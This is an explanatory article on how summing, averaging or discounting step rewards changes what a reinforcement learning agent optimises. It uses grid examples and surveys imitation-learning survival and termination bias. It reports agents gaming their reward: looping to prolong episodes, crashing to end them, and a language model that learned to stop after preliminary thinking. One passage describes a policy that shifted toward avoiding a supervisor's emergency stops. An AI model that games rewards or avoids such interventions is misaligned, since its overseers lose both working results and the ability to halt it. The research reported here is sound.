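# Sum, average or discounted sum: how adding up rewards changes what a reinforcement learning agent is rewarded for

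## Step rewards and the three ways of adding them up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that bring reward. Everything outside the agent is called the environment. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the step reward, which may be positive, zero or negative. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

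An agent receives a reward at each step of a run, but training needs a single score to maximise, so some rule has to combine the rewards. The usual rules are a plain sum, an average, and a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. The choice of rule can determine whether the best behaviour is to hurry to a goal, take a detour or never arrive.

### The agent and its environment

In this example, an agent moves on a grid with two rows and four columns. It starts in the top-left cell, and the goal is the top-right cell. At each step, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Each step that ends in the bottom row gives a reward of 1, and each step that ends in any other top-row cell gives 0. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 50 steps, the run stops.

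The state is everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next. Here it consists of the agent's cell and the number of steps it has taken, since the step count determines when the run stops. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (2025) also includes the time step in the state for finite-time tasks in general. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and step rewards from the start of a run to its end.

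An episode is a run that ends, whether at a goal, a failure or a step limit. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on what the chatbot and the user say. Other tasks, such as regulating the temperature of a building, have no natural end.

The standard mathematical model of this setup is the Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. On the grid every move succeeds, so each probability is 0 or 1. If the floor were slippery and moves could fail, some probabilities would be in between.

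The four ingredients do not determine how to combine the step rewards. The review adds the discount factor as an extra parameter for discounted problems, and it also describes the average-reward problem. The same grid with the same step rewards can therefore define several optimisation problems.

Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected score, which is the average score over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. If a policy is equally likely to produce a trajectory that scores 10 or one that scores 50, its expected score is 30. The aggregation rule is the function that turns a trajectory's step rewards into a score, so it is part of what training maximises. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that the choice of aggregation "defines the optimization objective", and proposes changing the rule rather than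 the rewards to obtain different behaviour.

### The formulas

Write r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the step rewards of an episode that lasts n steps. The undiscounted sum gives them all equal weight:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The per-episode average divides that sum by the number of steps:

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The discounted sum multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t−1 before adding:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

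The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1. When γ = 1, the formula gives the undiscounted sum, and when γ = 0, only the first reward counts. When γ = 0.9, the second reward counts for 90% of its value, the third for 81% and the eleventh for about 35%. Even if a run never ends, the sum is finite as long as γ is below 1 and the step rewards stay within fixed bounds. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

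For an unending run there is also a second kind of average. The long-run average is the limit, as n grows without bound, of the expected value of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The long-run average divides total reward by the number of steps, as the per-episode average does, but the run never ends, so the rewards in any finite opening stretch don't affect the result. A run that gives a reward of 1,000 on its first step and 1 on every later step has a long-run average of 1.

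The choice of rule usually depends on the type of task. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* recommends the undiscounted sum for tasks with a goal state. It recommends the long-run average when the discounted sum grows without bound as γ approaches 1, as happens when the agent can repeat a rewarding cycle forever. Murphy likewise replaces the sum with the average when the interaction may never end. These conventions keep the score finite, but they don't guarantee the behaviour the designer wanted, as the grid shows.

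### Three policies on one grid

The first policy, Direct, moves right three times and receives 0, 0 and 10. The Slow policy steps down into the bottom row, waits for three steps, moves right three times and then steps up into the goal. It receives 1 seven times, then 10. The Stay policy steps down and waits until the 50-step limit, receiving 1 on every step and never reaching the goal.

| Policy | Step rewards | Steps | Undiscounted sum | Per-episode average | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 |
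|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0, 0, 10 | 3 | 10 | **3.33** | 8.1 |
| Slow | 1 seven times, then 10 | 8 | 17 | 2.13 | **10.0** |
| Stay | 1 fifty times | 50 | **50** | 1 | 9.95 |

Only the discounted sums in the last column need explaining. Direct receives its 10 on the third step, where the weight is 0.9² = 0.81, so it scores 8.1. Slow's seven rewards of 1 contribute 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁶, or 5.22, and the goal on the eighth step contributes 0.9⁷ × 10, or 4.78, for a total of 10. Stay's fifty discounted rewards add up to 9.95.

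Stay has the highest undiscounted sum because it collects rewards for the most steps. Direct has the highest per-episode average, and Slow has the highest discounted sum, but Slow beats Stay by only 0.05, and a different value of γ can put another policy first. The table compares only these three policies. A policy that stayed in the bottom row and entered the goal on the fiftieth step would have an undiscounted sum of 59, higher than all three.

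The table has no column for the long-run average because these episodes end. That average applies once the task restarts. If the agent returns to the start after every episode without using a step, Direct earns 10 every three steps. Its long-run average is then 3.33, the same as its per-episode average, because every episode of Direct is identical.

The per-episode average and the long-run average can differ when episodes vary in length. Take a policy that tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode and follows either Direct or Stay. Its expected per-episode average is the midpoint of 3.33 and 1, about 2.17. Its long-run average is 1.13, because one episode of each kind brings in a total of 60 units of reward over 53 steps. The per-episode average gives a three-step episode the same weight as a fifty-step one, while the long-run average weights every step equally. Tang and colleagues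 warn that, for rules other than the sum and the discounted sum, scoring each trajectory and then taking the expectation can give a different answer from taking expected rewards first and then scoring those.

The disagreement between rules does not depend on the numbers in this grid. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, includes a diagram of a small environment in which the agent chooses once among three actions and then follows a fixed path forever. The survey's scores match steady rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step that begin after two, five and six steps without reward, respectively.

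- Under a plain sum over the first five steps, the actions score 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best.
- Under the discounted sum at γ = 0.9 they score 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, and the second is best.
- Under the long-run average the third is best, at 11 per step.

The plain sum needs the five-step cut-off in this example. Without it, all three totals would be infinite, so the rule could not rank them.

The results above are calculations, but Tang and colleagues also trained agents. Their simplest test was a grid of three rows and four columns, where each step gave a small negative reward that varied from cell to cell and the goal gave a positive one. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the score that will follow each action in each state, and altered it to work with different aggregation rules. When the score was the largest single discounted reward, the agent became indifferent to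 the negative rewards along the way and favoured shorter paths. When it was the smallest, the agent avoided risk. When it was the per-episode average, the agent maximised reward per step.

The twelve-cell example is little more than an illustration, but the same group found large effects in a physics simulation where the agent has to land a spacecraft. With a discounted sum at γ = 0.99, the agent learned a smooth descent that saved fuel. When the researchers kept the same reward function but subtracted the variance of the step rewards from that sum, the lander stayed in the air until the episode ended. A good landing brings a large reward and a bad one a large penalty, and both raise the variance.

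### Value functions, in two senses

Most learning algorithms evaluate actions before a trajectory is complete. To do this, they estimate the value function, which is the expected future score when the agent starts in a given state and follows a given policy. The discounted sum can be written recursively, since the score from any step onward equals the reward at that step plus γ times the score from the next step onward.

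We can check this on Direct by working backwards. The last step is worth 10. The step before it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, as in the table. The corresponding equation for expected scores is the Bellman equation, which many reinforcement learning methods are based on. The per-episode average can't be calculated backwards from a single number in this way, because updating an average also requires the number of rewards in it. Tang and colleagues therefore work backwards with two numbers, the running sum and the running length, and divide at the end.

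The term "value function" has a different meaning in the neighbouring field of weighted automata. A weighted automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a string of symbols, and each move carries a number called a weight. Computer scientists use these machines to specify, for example, how much energy a device may consume or how fast a server must respond. In this field, a value function turns a run's sequence of weights into one number, so it is an aggregation rule rather than an expectation about the future.

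*Quantitative Languages Defined by Functional Automata* (Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin, 2015) defines the sum, the mean and the discounted sum for finite sequences and calls them "measure functions". Its mean is the per-episode average. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) deals mainly with infinite sequences, so it uses the long-run average instead. It pairs the sum with energy use, the long-run average with response time, and the discounted sum with specifications in which an early failure matters more than a late one. It traces the discounted rule in games back to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. *Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) prefers the term "run aggregator" for these functions and lists "value function" as an alternative.

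The automata papers also address cases where the long-run average is undefined because the limit does not exist. For example, if a sequence alternates between blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s, and each new block is as long as everything before it, the running average swings forever between values near one third and near two thirds. Chatterjee and colleagues use the lower of the two limiting values, while Henzinger and colleagues define both a lower and an upper version of the average. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, the long-run average always exists if the policy depends only on the current state.

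Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that any automaton that uses the long-run average, with fractional weights between 0 and 1, has an equivalent whose weights are all 0 or 1. Under the discounted sum, they show, the same restriction reduces what automata can express. The long-run average depends only on how often each weight occurs in the long run, so a weight of one half can be replaced by 1 on every other occurrence and 0 on the rest. Discounting multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its position in the sequence, so it matters which occurrences receive the 1.

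## The undiscounted sum and the length of an episode

The order of the rewards does not affect the undiscounted sum. An episode that gives 10 on its first step and 0 on the next nine has the same sum as one that gives 0 on the first nine steps and 10 on the last. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) points out that an agent that maximises total reward is therefore indifferent between high rewards early and high rewards late. The length of the episode does matter to the agent, because every extra step adds its own reward to the total.

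### Adding a constant to every step reward

Suppose a designer adds the same number, c, to every step reward. For an episode of T steps, the new sum is

(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + cT

Adding a constant c to every reward in an episode of T steps changes the sum by cT. Two episodes of the same length keep their order, because their sums change by the same amount. If their lengths differ, some value of c will reverse the order. When chance plays a part, a policy's expected sum changes by c times its expected episode length.

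To show how much this matters, we add a trapdoor next to the start of the grid from the previous section. Entering it ends the run after one step with a reward of 0. The table gives the sums for the policy that enters the trapdoor and the three earlier policies as c falls.

| Policy | Steps | Original sum | c = −1 | c = −2 | c = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | **−6** |
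| Direct | 3 | 10 | 7 | **4** | −8 |
| Slow | 8 | 17 | **9** | 1 | −31 |
| Stay | 50 | **50** | 0 | −50 | −250 |

Among these four policies, Stay is best until c falls to about −0.79, Slow is best from there to −1.4, and Direct is best from −1.4 to −5. Below −5, the agent does best by failing at once. A penalty for the trapdoor only moves that last threshold, for example from −5 to −15 with a penalty of 20.

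Adding a positive constant to every step reward favors longer episodes. In a maze that gives −1 per step until the agent reaches the exit, a three-step route scores −3, and wandering until a 50-step limit scores −50. If the designer adds 2 to every step reward, the scores become 3 and 50, so wandering is now better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses the same kind of shift, to +1 per step, and notes that any optimal policy will then avoid the goal.

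According to the same work, adding a constant to every reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if all the trajectories possible from each state have the same length. Tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, and so do tasks that never end, provided the score stays finite. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) restricts reward shifting to tasks that never end, because in episodic tasks the shift changes the problem. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking of policies, so a designer can freely choose the unit of reward, though not the zero point.

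The identity implies that prolonging an episode always raises its sum if every step reward is positive, and always lowers it if every step reward is negative. A longer episode can still have a lower sum than a shorter one with better rewards, but only if the difference in length is small enough. For example, if all step rewards lie between 1 and 3, an episode more than three times as long as another always has the higher sum.

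Engineers use the rule on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to walk, adds a constant positive "survival reward" on every step to encourage longer episodes. Later sections cover step costs, which are negative rewards given on every step.

Summing rewards can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, using a second model to score each step of the written reasoning. One response from training had three steps of preliminary thinking, which earned a total of 2.71, followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong, which earned a total of −0.17. The full response scored 2.54, less than it would have scored by stopping after the thinking. Training on the sum did push the model towards thinking without solving. They also observed that the range of possible sums grows with the number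 of steps. Training on the sum collapsed near the beginning, but it became stable when they used the lowest step reward instead.

### The value of the end

An episode's sum of rewards stays the same if we keep adding zeros after the episode ends. Textbooks use this to treat episodes and unending runs alike. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the convention that the agent enters an "absorbing state" after the last step, stays there whatever it does and receives zero reward. Continuing an episode is therefore worthwhile only if the remaining rewards add up to more than zero.

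The constant c changes the ranking because it applies only to the steps before an episode ends. Suppose we pad every episode on the grid to 50 steps with zeros, and the padding stays at zero when the designer adds c. If the designer added c to the padding as well, every episode would gain 50c and the order would stay the same.

Learning algorithms usually assume, in a single line of code, that no reward follows the end of an episode. The line estimates the value of an action by adding the step reward to the estimated value of the next state, and it drops the second term if the episode has ended. *ReBound* (2026) gives this formula for a driving agent whose episodes end at a collision. A flag equal to 1 at a collision removes all later value, so only the last reward remains. If the agent expects negative rewards from driving on, it can avoid them by crashing.

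Zero is a reasonable value for the end of an episode if the designer chose the step rewards with it in mind, but it is arbitrary if the reward function comes from data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a function learned from preferences between pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to this function does not change how well it fits the preferences, but if an agent uses the function as a reward, the constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. The paper proposes including the absorbing state in the data, with zero-reward transitions to itself, so that the learned function has a fixed zero point.

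Ending an episode artificially can also distort what an agent learns. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied agents that a supervisor can halt with an emergency stop. One test took an existing policy for landing a simulated spacecraft and trained it further with an additional reward that was always zero. This should have left the policy unchanged, but the algorithm treated each emergency stop as a true end of the episode, so the policy shifted towards avoiding stops and its success rate collapsed. The alternative is truncation, in which the run stops but the algorithm still estimates the value of what would have followed.

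*Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies a related error in agents that learn to reach goals by comparing the futures that follow different actions. When failure cuts a run short, part of its future is missing, and the standard method overestimates the value of the actions that led to the failure. Correcting for the missing future improved survival and success at reaching goals.

### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

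The best-documented effects of assigning zero value to the end of an episode come from adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to be indistinguishable from an expert. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's. The more the agent's behaviour looks like the expert's, the higher its reward. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016.

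Let D be the probability, according to the discriminator, that a given state-action pair came from the expert. Researchers commonly used one of two rewards:

- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
- log D, which is always negative

Both formulas increase with D, so both seem to reward imitation. When the discriminator cannot tell the agent from the expert, D is 0.5 and the two rewards are +0.69 and −0.69 per step. A perfect imitator would collect a total of 6.9 in ten steps and 69 in a hundred with the first formula. These systems normally use a discounted sum, but γ is so close to 1 that the length of the episode still greatly affects the total.

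Kostrikov and colleagues analyzed an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy returns from the second state to the first once before finishing. With the positive formula and a fully trained discriminator, each move from the first state to the second earns about 0.30, the move to the goal earns 0.48, and the move back earns almost nothing (the paper's figures use base-10 logarithms). The expert's route totals 0.78 and the detour 1.08. Discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers these totals only to 0.77 and 1.06, so the agent still earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

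Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this "survival bias" in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. The opposite fault is "termination bias", in which negative rewards lead the agent to end the episode as quickly as it can.

Either bias can look like successful imitation. In the simulated task Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls into a bad pose. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing from the demonstrations. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The positive formula failed completely on tasks where speed mattered. The agent did not learn to reach or push a block with a robot arm, even from 600 human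 demonstrations.

They fixed this by having the discriminator score the end of the episode too. They added the absorbing state to both the expert's and the agent's data, marked it with an extra indicator, and gave it a learned reward in place of zero. The absorbing state gets a high reward if the expert finishes quickly, because it is then common in the expert's data, and a low reward if the expert stays upright for as long as possible. With this change, the agent learned the robot-arm tasks from the same kind of demonstrations.

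Because the absorbing state repeats for ever, a reward of r per step there is worth r/(1 − γ), by the formula from the previous section. Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they used the formula than when they let the algorithm estimate the value step by step. Later work with a different family of imitation algorithms favours the formula. *LS-IQ* (2023) builds it into the method, and *RAPID* (2025), which trains drones to fly fast among obstacles, reports that it significantly improves stability. The better choice seems to depend on the algorithm.

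Another weakness of a single absorbing state is that success and failure both lead to it. Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. Two, Empty and DoorKey, end only at the goal. The other three can also end in failure, when the agent opens a door of the wrong colour (GoToDoor), opens the doors in the wrong order (RedBlueDoors) or steps into lava (DistShift).

They also proposed a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Suppose it gives +R for each move the expert would make and −R for any other, and the expert needs p steps. Copying the expert earns pR. An agent that stops one step short and then alternates between wrong and right moves never has more than (p − 1)R, because each right move only cancels the wrong one before it. If wrong moves earn 0 instead, as with the positive formula, the same loop adds R every two steps. Under a discounted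 sum with no time limit, looping then earns more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62.

The table shows the share of test runs in which the agent completed the task. The two constant rewards use no demonstrations at all.

| Step reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
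| Negative, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit. A constant negative reward was enough to solve Empty every time and cross the lava room in 65% of runs, so success in such tasks is weak evidence of imitation. The neutral reward did best overall, but each figure comes from 60 test runs of three trained agents, and its lead over the negative reward in GoToDoor is small. The learned end reward did worst in GoToDoor, where most ways of ending are failures. Its results come from the researchers' own reimplementation, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

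Rewards that are neutral in theory can still favour early endings in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found this effect at the start of training when they examined the same formula in another algorithm. The discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so D is low and most of the agent's rewards are negative. The argument with +R and −R relies on the assumption that the discriminator already recognises every expert move.

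In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a quick test for the two biases. Their tasks EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− share the same three states. The agent can move between the first two until it reaches a limit of ten steps, or end the episode by moving to the third. In EarlyTerm+ the reward is always +1, so staying for ten steps scores 10 and leaving after two steps scores 2. In EarlyTerm− the reward is always −1, so the best policy is to leave.

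The researchers trained each algorithm 15 times. The imitation algorithms learned from demonstrations by an optimal expert. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse. Anyone who tested GAIL on only one of the tasks could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about it. Another algorithm learned from preferences between segments of behaviour, which the researchers derived from the true reward. Its performance varied between expert and random from one run to the next. It compared segments of equal length and gave them all the same reward, so the sign of its reward depended on the network's initialization.

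One way to avoid the problem is to make every episode equally long, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends for comparing algorithms. However, this does not suit every task. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for better formulas for the imitation reward. They fixed episodes at 1,000 steps in simulated robot tasks, but let the length vary in small arcade games because fixing it there made performance much worse.

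The bias is still a concern in robotics. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, warn that an agent with positive learned rewards may "stay alive" and never complete its task. They subtract the maximum possible reward from the reward at each step, which makes every reward negative. This suits their tasks, where success ends the episode. If dropping an object also ended the episode, the same shift would give the robot a reason to drop objects.

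### Runs that never end

If an episode never ends, undiscounted sums can all be infinite, as with the steady rewards in the previous section, or may not exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. The sum is still finite if the rewards eventually stop, as they do when an agent reaches a goal and receives zero from then on.

Even when every policy has a finite sum, there may be no best policy. In an example from Hutter, an agent receives nothing until it first switches from one action to another. If it switches at step k, it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k. This reward keeps growing with k, from 0.5 at step 2 to 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100.

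With a horizon of m steps, only the first m rewards count, and the best choice is to wait until step m and collect (m−1)/m. Waiting from step k to step k+1 raises the reward by 1/(k(k+1)), and the undiscounted sum does not penalize delay. With no horizon, switching one step later is always better. The rewards approach 1 but never reach it, and an agent that waits forever receives 0.

An agent could still get a reward as close to 1 as its designer likes, for instance 0.999 by switching at step 1,000. But we can't find a good policy by taking the best policy for each m and letting m grow. The best switching time grows with m, so in the limit the agent never switches and gets the worst possible score.

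Planning a fixed number of steps ahead does not help. Suppose the agent always plans for the current step and the next. Switching now gives a reward of (k−1)/k and switching at the next step gives k/(k+1), which is more, so the agent plans to wait one step and then switch. One step later it faces the same comparison and puts off the switch again.

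## The discounted sum and the preference for early reward

Hutter's agent puts off its reward forever because the undiscounted sum counts a late reward as much as an early one. Under the discounted sum, switching at step k is worth γᵏ⁻¹ × (k−1)/k. The reward, (k−1)/k, grows with k, but its weight, γᵏ⁻¹, shrinks. A best policy now exists, and how long the agent waits under it depends on γ. With γ = 0.9, switching at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 is worth 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525, so step 4 is best. With γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best.

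### Geometric weights and the effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … form a geometric sequence, in which each weight is γ times the one before. This leads to the formula for the discounted sum V of a steady reward r. After the first reward, the agent faces the same endless stream again, one step later, so V = r + γV, which gives V = r/(1−γ). With r = 1, the sum rises from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

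Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. A reward of r on every step forever has the same discounted value as r on each of 1/(1−γ) steps without discounting. Rewards after the horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is ten steps, but the first ten steps carry only 65% of the total weight, and a reward of 1,000 on step 31 adds 42 to the score.

Hutter defines the horizon more narrowly, as the number of steps that carry half the weight, which is 7 at γ = 0.9 and 14 at γ = 0.95. Under either definition, the horizon stays the same as the agent gets older, and for any fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. In Hutter's example, five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

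We can also read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. The agent then reaches step t with probability γᵗ⁻¹. If it adds up its rewards without discounting, its expected sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the discounted sum. The expected number of steps is 1/(1−γ), so the effective horizon is also the average length of the run.

This reading assumes that the end of the run is worth zero and that the risk of ending is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore also list two others. One treats γ as an interest rate, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about 11% per step. The other treats it as a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite.

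### The price of waiting

A reward b received k steps from now has the same value as a reward a received now when b = a/γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, a reward has to be 2.87 times as large to make up for a delay of ten steps, and about 38,000 times as large for a delay of a hundred. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 1.11 and 2.73.

The same comparison determines when an agent should collect a reward that grows while the agent waits. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find one rule behind such decisions in biology, economics and machine learning: wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. With discrete steps, the agent should wait if the next reward is more than 1/γ times the present one, which is about 1.11 times at γ = 0.9. The agent should therefore collect the reward immediately if it grows by 10% per step, and never collect it if it grows by 12%. If the reward grows by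 a fixed amount per step, the agent should wait at first and then collect it. For example, a reward worth t at step t has its highest discounted value at steps 9 and 10, so the agent should collect it at either one.

Patience also affects whether an agent should give up immediate reward for information. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 on every play. A second machine pays either 1 on every play, with probability 0.2, or nothing on every play. One play of the second machine reveals which kind it is, but earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 less on average than playing the first. With probability 0.2, the agent then earns an extra 0.4 on every later play, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per later play. The discounted sum of these gains is 0.08γ/(1−γ), which exceeds the initial loss of 0.4 only if γ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general condition and treat the information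 as an asset that pays a dividend.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulations comparing an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also values information. In two tasks that require several observations, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, because the horizon was shorter than the number of observations they needed. At γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. In a third task, with only one way to gather information, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

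### Postponing costs

The weights shrink negative rewards too. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 counts as −10 now and as −3.49 ten steps later. An agent that can't avoid a penalty therefore scores higher by postponing it, and a penalty postponed for ever doesn't lower its score at all.

Delay raises the discounted sum even when the penalty grows, provided it grows by a factor of less than 1/γ per step. Suppose the penalty of 10 rises by 5% for every step of delay. After 50 steps it has reached 115, but its discounted value has fallen to 0.59. The agent therefore does better to wait again at every step. Tannira and Bettencourt compare this "seemingly 'rational' but ruinous course" to runaway debt.

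A penalty for each step of waiting can remove the incentive to delay a loss. At γ = 0.9, delaying a fixed loss of 10 by one step reduces its discounted size by 1, so if the penalty for waiting is more than 1 per step, the agent should accept the loss immediately. Tannira and Bettencourt use this mechanism to explain why many people prefer to get a loss over with, treating dread as the penalty for waiting.

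When a gain comes before a loss, raising γ can change the best choice twice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, discounting shrinks the 50 too much, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

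### The grid as γ varies

The grid from the first section has the same property. Direct scores 10γ², Slow scores 1 + γ + … + γ⁶ + 10γ⁷, and Stay scores 1 + γ + … + γ⁴⁹.

| γ | Effective horizon | Direct | Slow | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.900 | **1.430** | 1.429 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | **3.600** | 2.710 | 2.500 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 7.225 | **7.735** | 6.665 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 9.025 | 13.017 | **18.461** |

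Among these three policies, Direct has the highest discounted sum only when γ is between about 0.42 and 0.82. Below 0.42, the goal reward on the third step is discounted so heavily that taking the immediate 1 in the bottom row is better. Slow and Stay then have almost equal sums, because they differ only from the eighth step onward, where the weight is close to zero. Above 0.82, the goal reward loses less by being delayed, so Slow does best by collecting seven small rewards first. Just above 0.90, Stay becomes the best policy, because its 43 further rewards of 1 are worth more after discounting than the 10 that Slow collects on step 8.

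An agent that can choose any policy has a better option than Slow for most values of γ. It can step down, move right three times and step up into the goal, earning rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10. Direct has a higher discounted sum than this five-step detour only when γ is between 0.5 and about 0.69. The detour is the best policy on either side of that range, up to γ = 0.9.

From the cell below the goal, the agent can enter the goal for a reward of 10, or wait one step for a reward of 1 and then enter, which is worth 1 + 10γ. Waiting is better if γ is above 0.9. The same comparison applies on each later step, so the agent then does best to stay in the bottom row as long as it can and enter the goal on step 50.

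The best policy reaches the goal in 50 steps when γ is 0.95, 5 steps when it is 0.85 and 3 steps when it is 0.6. At 0.3, it takes 5 steps again. Lowering γ doesn't always make the agent arrive sooner, because it makes the agent favour whatever reward comes soonest, which on this grid is the reward of 1 in the bottom row. If the goal gave the only reward, the shortest route would be best for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

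### Two published examples

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020) analyses an agent that repeatedly chooses between two loops. The printer loop takes five steps and gives a reward of 5 at the end, an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes ten steps and gives 20 at the end, an average of 2 per step.

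Ten steps are enough to compare the loops under the discounted sum, because either choice then brings the agent back to the start. Two trips round the printer loop are worth 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹, and one trip round the mail loop is worth 20γ⁹. These are equal when γ⁵ = 1/3, so the agent prefers the printer loop when γ is below 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803, and the mail loop when γ is above it. Schneckenreither corrects earlier work that put the threshold at 0.75.

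Schneckenreither also trained agents on this task with Q-learning. At γ = 0.99, the agent learned values of 191.07 for the mail loop and 186.51 for the printer loop, so it chose the mail. At γ = 0.8, it learned 3.01 for the mail and 3.05 for the printer. Because of that difference of about 1%, it chose the printer loop, which gives half as much reward per step.

The higher γ slowed learning. The values took 10.3 million steps to settle at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.5 million at γ = 0.8. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that discounting helps these algorithms converge, because each update shrinks the differences between candidate value functions. When γ is close to 1, each update shrinks them only slightly.

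The second example is the diagram in Kaelbling, Littman and Moore from the first section. By the formula for a constant reward, its three paths, which give 2, 10 and 11 per step after delays of two, five and six steps, are worth

2γ²/(1−γ), 10γ⁵/(1−γ) and 11γ⁶/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears in all three, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The first path is best until γ reaches about 0.585, where γ³ = 1/5, and the second is best from there until γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. The third path gives 10% more than the second but starts one step later, so it is best only when 1.1γ is greater than 1. At γ = 0.9, the value used in the survey, the second path is still slightly ahead.

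### Why geometric discounting keeps plans consistent

An agent that reconsiders its plan at any step k gives the next reward a weight of 1 again, the one after that γ, and so on. Each weight is therefore larger than it was at the start by the same factor, 1/γᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying every plan's score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

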